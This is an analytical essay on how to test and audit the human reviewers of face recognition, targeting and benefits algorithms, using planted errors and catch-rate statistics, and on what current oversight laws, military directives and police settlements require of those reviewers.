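If an airport screener misses a gun image projected onto the X-ray of a harmless bag, the bag goes through and no harm is done, but a targeting officer who misses a planted error approves an attack on a school. Tests of targeting officers therefore need a safeguard that prevents the attack even if the officer being tested approves it.

The safest way to test reviewers is on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons or police dispatchers. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so an organisation might prefer to plant cases in the live queue. The software then has to stop every planted case from going past the reviewer, even if the reviewer approves it, and a second barrier should reject any that get through. For example, weapon-planning software could refuse the planted coordinates. Someone outside the team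 should keep the list of planted cases and be on duty whenever one is in the queue.

A planted case, and any alert it triggers, should reach only the reviewer. At Kenwood High School, each alert went to 15 people, so a planted image of a gun could have brought armed police, as happened when the system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Air-defence crews have so little time that simulated missiles should be planted only in exercises with the launchers disconnected.

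Catching a planted error can also cause trouble, because a conscientious analyst might phone a colleague about it or correct a database. The tester therefore needs to tell her about the test soon after she records her decision.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers miss a share *m* of errors. The chance that they catch all of *n* planted errors is then

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

Reviewers who miss 5% of errors have only a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching all of 60 planted errors, so catching all 60 is good evidence that their miss rate is lower than 5%. When reviewers catch all of *n* planted errors, the tester can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 planted errors, all of them caught.

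Even one or two misses weaken the conclusion considerably:

| Planted errors missed | Upper limit on the miss rate with 60 planted | With 300 planted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.1% |

A reviewer who handles 60 cases a day, 3% of them planted errors, will see 60 planted errors in about 33 working days and 300 in about 167. Pooling a team's results is faster but can hide a bad reviewer. If nine people miss 1% of errors and the tenth misses 40%, the team's average miss rate is just under 5%.

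Comparing individuals reliably takes many cases. At the European airport, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between the screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. The number rose as the screeners improved, because people who all score above 90% are hard to rank.

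#### When real errors are harder

The 3/*n* rule applies only to errors like the planted ones. If reviewers are twice as likely to miss a real error as a planted one, catching 60 out of 60 planted errors shows only that they miss fewer than about 10% of real errors. The gap can be much wider if the planted errors are easy and the real ones are hard. Reviewers who catch 99% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones are 50 times as likely to miss a hard error as an easy one.

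| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90% | 10% | 94% |
| Real | 30% | 70% | 65% |

Planting 3,000 errors instead of 300 would only measure the 94% catch rate more precisely. The tester needs harder cases, and the best source is real errors that someone has already missed. Reporting the catch rate separately for easy and hard cases also helps.

Planting errors also makes them more common, so reviewers are more likely to be looking for them. An organisation that tests its reviewers for a month and then stops can't assume that they will keep catching the same share of errors.

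### Auditing real decisions

Planted errors may differ from real ones, so an organisation also has to check the cases its reviewers approved. It can give a random sample of them to a different reviewer who has more time, a separate source of information and no knowledge of the first decision.

Suppose reviewers handled 10,000 cases and rejected 100, of which 80 really were wrong. Auditors re-examine 500 of the 9,900 approved cases and find 10 wrong ones, or 2%. About 198 of all the approved cases are then probably wrong, and the catch rate is

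80 / (80 + 198) = 29%.

The override rate is 1%, as in the first table. With only 10 errors in the sample, the true catch rate could be from about 18% to 46%, and even 46% is poor. The auditors will also overlook some errors, so the catch rate may be even lower. If they rely on the same outdated record as the reviewers, they will not notice that it is outdated.

Auditors also need checking. When the New York department's audit section began reviewing stops, it found far more of them lawful than the monitor did. Their results became similar only after the monitor's team worked with the section.

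Sampling from the files also misses cases that were never filed. In Denerstein's 2025 audits, officers had filed the required report for only 71% of the stops reviewed. Police reviewers found some of the unreported stops by watching body camera video. Auditors of an automated system could similarly start with the search log or arrest list and work back to the approvals.

An audit is of little use if managers ignore it. The department's audit section judged 305 stops unlawful in the first half of 2025. Local commands took no action in 97 of these cases and rejected the finding in another 29. In Brooklyn South, senior officers repeatedly called in commanders, who eventually disciplined or reassigned officers with repeated failings, and missing paperwork fell to 1% of the encounters reviewed. By January 2026, commands there were again leaving repeat failures undisciplined. Audits can also lapse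 unnoticed. Lane reports that the department failed to audit the citywide Community Response Team's stops for about three years.

#### Audits of procedure

British regulators have audited police face recognition, mostly to check whether forces follow data protection rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined policies and records, watched demonstrations of the technology and interviewed staff (Biometric Update, *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*). It rated the Metropolitan Police's searches of stored photographs "reasonable" overall but made three urgent recommendations (Biometric Update, *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*). Such an audit can show that a force has a rule about reviewing matches, but not how many false matches the reviewers stop.

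Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises an inspection published in 2026. The inspectors found that police forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used searches of stored photographs, and that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match.

#### Outcomes and near misses

Following each case to its end is slower but can reveal errors that no reviewer would find in the file. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face recognition search. He said the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall, eight inches shorter than he is. He was held for two days and the case was eventually dismissed, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The Legal Aid Society, which represented him, counts seven wrongful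 arrests involving face recognition in five years. A police force could keep its own count by sending every collapsed case back to the people who approved the match.

Outcomes are imperfect evidence, because a case may collapse even though the police had the right person, and an innocent defendant may plead guilty. Still, counting outcomes can show where to look for problems. About one in five stops by New York's specialised units led to an arrest, compared with more than two in five by other officers. The monitor also found that 17% of the specialised units' stops were unlawful, compared with 6% of other officers' stops.

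A near miss is an error that got past the check but did no harm because a later step or luck stopped it. If an armed team calls off a raid because a neighbour happens to mention that Lund has moved, nobody is hurt, but the check has failed just as badly as if the raid had gone ahead. The record of a near miss should state what the reviewer saw and who noticed the mistake. Near misses are also good errors to plant in later tests. Staff will report fewer near misses if they expect punishment, so a manager may have to treat an honest report more leniently than a pattern of careless approvals found in an audit.

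### When to suspend the system

Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force had counted only one false match in 383,000 scans, and a single error can't show whether some groups face more errors than others.

An operator should set the limits for suspending the system before seeing any results, and decide what will replace it during a suspension. Police can go back to other ways of finding suspects, but an air-defence commander can't simply switch off the radar, and may have to close the airspace or require approval from a headquarters that has flight data.

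Any of these results should be enough to suspend the system:

- Reviewers miss too many planted errors. If the limit is 5% and they miss one of 60, the operator can no longer show that they meet it, and should test further before relying on them where a mistake could kill. If they miss seven, they almost certainly don't meet it.
- A fresh review of approved cases finds more wrong ones than the limit allows, or finds a fault that many cases share, such as an outdated database.
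- The override rate stays the same for a source of cases known to be much worse.
- Most approvals take less time than the required check.
- Errors fall much more often on one group of people than on others.
- A planted case gets past the point where the software should have held it.
- The software, the threshold or the database has changed, and nobody has repeated the tests.
- Audits have stopped, or the records are too poor to audit.

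## Writing the requirement and assigning responsibility

An organisation that suspends a system because its reviewers miss too many errors does more than most laws require. Rules on human oversight usually require a person to be present, trained or able to intervene, but they rarely set the share of errors that person must stop. The table shows how six requirements would apply to a reviewer who attends the training, follows the procedure and approves every case.

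| Requirement | Operative words | Could that reviewer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" | Yes, on most readings |
| EU AI Act, identifying people at a distance | "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" | Yes, if a colleague approves too |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes |
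| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | training to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Yes |
| Experts' text for a weapons agreement, 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Probably |
| Detroit police settlement, 2024 | "independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to a crime" | Not without finding some evidence |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover many uses in face recognition, policing and public benefits, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for the main list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to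 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

Nearly all of this concerns what reviewers are able to do, so a welfare officer who has read a leaflet on automation bias and has a button for rejecting cases can comply without ever using the button. The leaflet may not help much. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they still deferred to it in more than half of their disagreements.

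The Act requires manufacturers to declare the system's accuracy, but it doesn't require anyone to do the same for the reviewers. The most useful provision is Article 26, which requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A regulator could reasonably demand test results as proof of competence, though the Act doesn't require this.

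Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that checks whether travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can easily lead to arrest or deportation, so the waiver could remove the rule where it is most needed.

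The Act doesn't define "separately". It could mean that the second person must not know the first one's answer, but the preamble suggests that it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. Three trained FBI examiners, one more than the Act requires, each compared Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint with the one from Madrid, so the laboratory would have met this standard.

When police search recorded footage, Article 26 also forbids them from making a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the software's output. An officer who glances at the two faces and agrees can argue that the decision was not based solely on that output.

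### American weapons policy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires the armed forces to design weapons that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. Designing a weapon this way doesn't ensure that people exercise that judgement well. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the context. This reasoning has some merit, since a Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't do what a planner can do in a month. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the same ambiguous wording when it revised the 2012 version. Without a stated minimum, it is hard to show that anyone has exercised too little judgement.

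The directive sets stricter requirements for the machines than for their operators. The armed forces must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who try to defeat them. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request operator input. Operators must be trained, but nobody has to measure how many attacks on wrong targets they stop. At Minab, both missiles apparently did what their operators intended, since the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

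The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. Maven is a planning program, so the directive largely didn't cover the part of the chain where the wrong record went unnoticed. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps.

Responsibility can be unclear even when the requirement covers the weapon. In an example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone attack on a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and carry out an unlawful strike, it is uncertain whether the commander is responsible for it.

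The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report summarised in RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). The memorandum holds commanders accountable for obligations on free speech, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, but has no clause on reviewing targets. It also leaves accountability inside the military chain of command and gives no role to an outside regulator, according to an introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations.

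The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 addresses the problem more directly. According to NDTV, it warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Senate defence bill would legally require human judgement, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found no detail in it about what that judgement would look like. The bill's requirement to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress might be more useful, because the reported incidents could be counted.

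### International agreements on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other governments have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, including programs like Maven as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a government could meet the training commitment just by holding a course.

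In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. Government experts will do the work and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

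The starting point is the elements that the GGE on LAWS adopted by consensus on 4 September. Its chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them in a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described the weapons concerned as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If the instrument keeps that definition, it won't cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

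The Washington Post reported that, on the last day, American and Russian diplomats got a provision removed that would have had a person verify any AI-selected target before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* also summarises the report, which relied on three unnamed people who knew about the closed session. But Austria's delegate complained on the record that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

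With the provision gone, a government could claim to exercise control through the weapon's design and area of operation, with nobody looking at individual targets. The provision wouldn't have guaranteed a good check, since an officer can "verify" a name in 20 seconds. Türkiye said for the record that the words on control and human judgement set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

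Australia's coalition partners already work under three different standards, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Officers from two countries could therefore review the same target in the same headquarters under different rules.

### Police rules that require other evidence

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after a face recognition search and a line-up had both wrongly identified him. He sued, and under the settlement of June 2024, officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up, according to the ACLU of Michigan. They need other evidence before they can hold the line-up. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes the standard as independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

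To meet that standard, somebody has to find a fact, such as the location of a phone, and write it down where a judge can read it; a reviewer's agreement with the software isn't enough. Detroit's earlier remedy was to add approvals. The department told the television station WXYZ that after Williams's arrest it had introduced three independent sign-offs before investigators could use a match. But three people can sign off after looking at the same two faces, without finding any new fact. The sign-offs seem to have been in place in February 2023, when officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff.

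Officers could still undermine the settlement by accepting weak evidence, such as the fact that a robbery suspect lives in Detroit, which is true of hundreds of thousands of people. Several of the settlement's terms let outsiders notice this. The people who run the searches must disclose anything that made a result less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they used the technology, as Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports. The police also agreed to review their cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. A federal court can enforce these terms until mid-2028.

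Maryland's 2024 law has a similar aim but looser wording. It calls for "additional, independently obtained evidence" besides the match. The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to specify that a line-up doesn't count as such evidence. Otherwise an officer could argue that the witness had chosen independently of the software.

Both rules will let some guilty people go. If the only evidence against a robber is a few seconds of clear footage, the robber may go free even when the match is correct.

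### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that such requirements can do harm even when everybody obeys them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments treat human oversight as the safeguard that makes a risky algorithm acceptable.
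2. The safeguard works only if people can recognise bad advice and reject it, without rejecting too much good advice.
3. Research shows that people mostly can't.
4. The requirement therefore protects the public much less than it appears to.
5. Because it appears to protect them, agencies can adopt flawed systems without justifying them, and can blame front-line staff for the results.

The first premise fits how officials have responded to criticism. The Israeli army answered reports about Lavender by pointing to the people who made the key decisions, and the Pentagon responded similarly to questions about its new targeting doctrine.

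The third premise is too broad, because skilled people who can see the evidence sometimes do what the policies expect of them. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, and people sorting pictures of birds did better with an AI than either the people or the AI did alone. A narrower version of the premise still holds, because few of the policies require reviewers to be skilled or to have any evidence to look at.

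Another reply is that removing the person may be worse. Michigan's fraud findings held up more often when staff had been involved than when the computer had decided alone, but this is only modest support because the two groups of cases may have differed. The reply also doesn't address Green's proposal, which would require an agency to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit both for democratic approval. An agency that couldn't show this would have to do without the system rather than run it unattended.

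The fifth premise depends on what agencies would have done without the requirement, which is hard to establish. Michigan's unemployment agency let its computer decide many fraud cases alone, so it evidently didn't need the appearance of oversight to adopt a bad system. Green's remedy would also be harder to apply in war, because an army can't try out a targeting program on the enemy in advance. But it could test its reviewers on old targets whose true identity it has since learned.

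### Who answers for an error that passed through many hands

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that blame falls on the nearest human operator in a similar way, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed an open valve was shut because a light showed that the system had ordered it to close.

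The Uber crash in Arizona ended much as Elish would predict. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The employee at the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but she hadn't designed the job, which was to watch a car drive itself.

Elish's cases illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is. Military inquiries have sometimes spread the blame more widely. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, including managers. After Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people, including a general.

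Commanders decide how many targets to approve in a day, how many reviewers to assign and whether anyone may dismiss an alert. A commander who approves 1,000 targets can't personally check every record, but can be held responsible for those decisions. The reviewer should answer for errors she could have found with the information and time she had. If her commander allowed 20 seconds per name, she couldn't have found most errors.

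Data owners are often overlooked, because their mistake may be years old and nobody has tied it to a particular decision. Turning the analyst's remark about Minab into a correction needed to be somebody's job. European law requires police to keep personal data accurate. Directive 3000.09 requires that relevant staff be able to audit a weapon's data sources, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping a target database up to date.

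Vendors are accountable mainly through their contracts. Palantir maintains that it wasn't responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* can protect a military supplier from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't. The warning condition could matter if a company learned that users relied on its program for a check the program didn't perform.

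Government policy is reducing what vendors can do about misuse. The Pentagon now wants them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on. Although this protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle, it also means that a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault can warn the military but can't stop it from using the system.

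#### Automation bias and war crimes

Criminal guilt is much narrower than responsibility in this wider sense. Coco reviewed the psychology of automation bias to ask how it affects individual responsibility for war crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules those out. An officer who sincerely took a school for a naval base, because the screen labelled it as one, didn't intend to attack civilians. Automation bias can help explain how an unreasonable mistake could be honest, though it isn't a defence in itself.

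Some courts have accepted less than full intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, which makes the officer's awareness of the risk decisive. Her trust in the screen is a weak excuse if she knew that one name in ten was wrong or dismissed an alert about old data, but a strong one if the alert never reached her. Training on automation bias also weakens the excuse, because an officer who has taken the course can hardly claim she didn't know that people can be misled by machines.

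A subordinate's honest mistake can also protect a commander from liability. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but if the subordinate made an honest mistake, there may be no crime. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the commander himself was reckless, for instance in setting aside the alerts. The UN mission's finding of recklessness at Minab was about the conduct of the United States, and a case against an individual would need evidence of what that person knew.

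No one faced criminal charges over Kunduz. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said in 2016 that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

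### A requirement that an inspector can test

A rule for armed police raids like the one at Mill Street could be written so that an outsider can find out whether the police follow it:

- **Information:** The reviewer sees the original image, the date and origin of the address, and one source about the occupants that doesn't come from the arrest file.
- **Time:** The reviewer has at least 30 minutes for each case. A case that nobody has reviewed does not go ahead.
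- **Authority to stop:** The reviewer can stop the raid alone. Only the chief constable can overrule her, in writing and before the team leaves.
- **Catch rate:** Reviewers stop at least 90% of planted errors of each kind. If they don't, the force suspends raids that depend on a match.
- **Owner of the record:** A named official answers for the accuracy of the addresses and has staff to correct them.

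The inspector could check the first two from the log of files opened and the times of approval. To test the third, he could plant a bad case and see whether the reviewer still refuses it when the team leader is impatient. The fourth takes more work, because reviewers have to catch all of about 30 planted errors of one kind to show with 95% confidence that they stop at least 90% of such errors. Covering wrong addresses, false matches and lost warnings would take about 90 planted errors. A small force may not carry out that many raids in a year, so it would have to test its reviewers on old files or share reviewers with neighbouring forces.

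The numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A 90% catch rate might be more than enough for a letter about overpaid benefits but far too low for a missile strike. Managers will also be tempted to plant errors that are easy to catch, so somebody outside the force should choose them.

Emergencies need a separate rule, because the police cannot wait 30 minutes if the robber is holding a hostage. The chief constable could waive the time limit, provided the team knows the address is unverified and the inspector later reviews every waiver. If waivers become routine, the force is no longer using the system it tested.

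Naming an owner of the record could just create another person to blame. An official with 200,000 old addresses and two clerks can't keep them accurate, but she can mark those nobody has confirmed within a year. The rule should give her the power to block any raid that relies on a marked address until an officer finds out who lives there.
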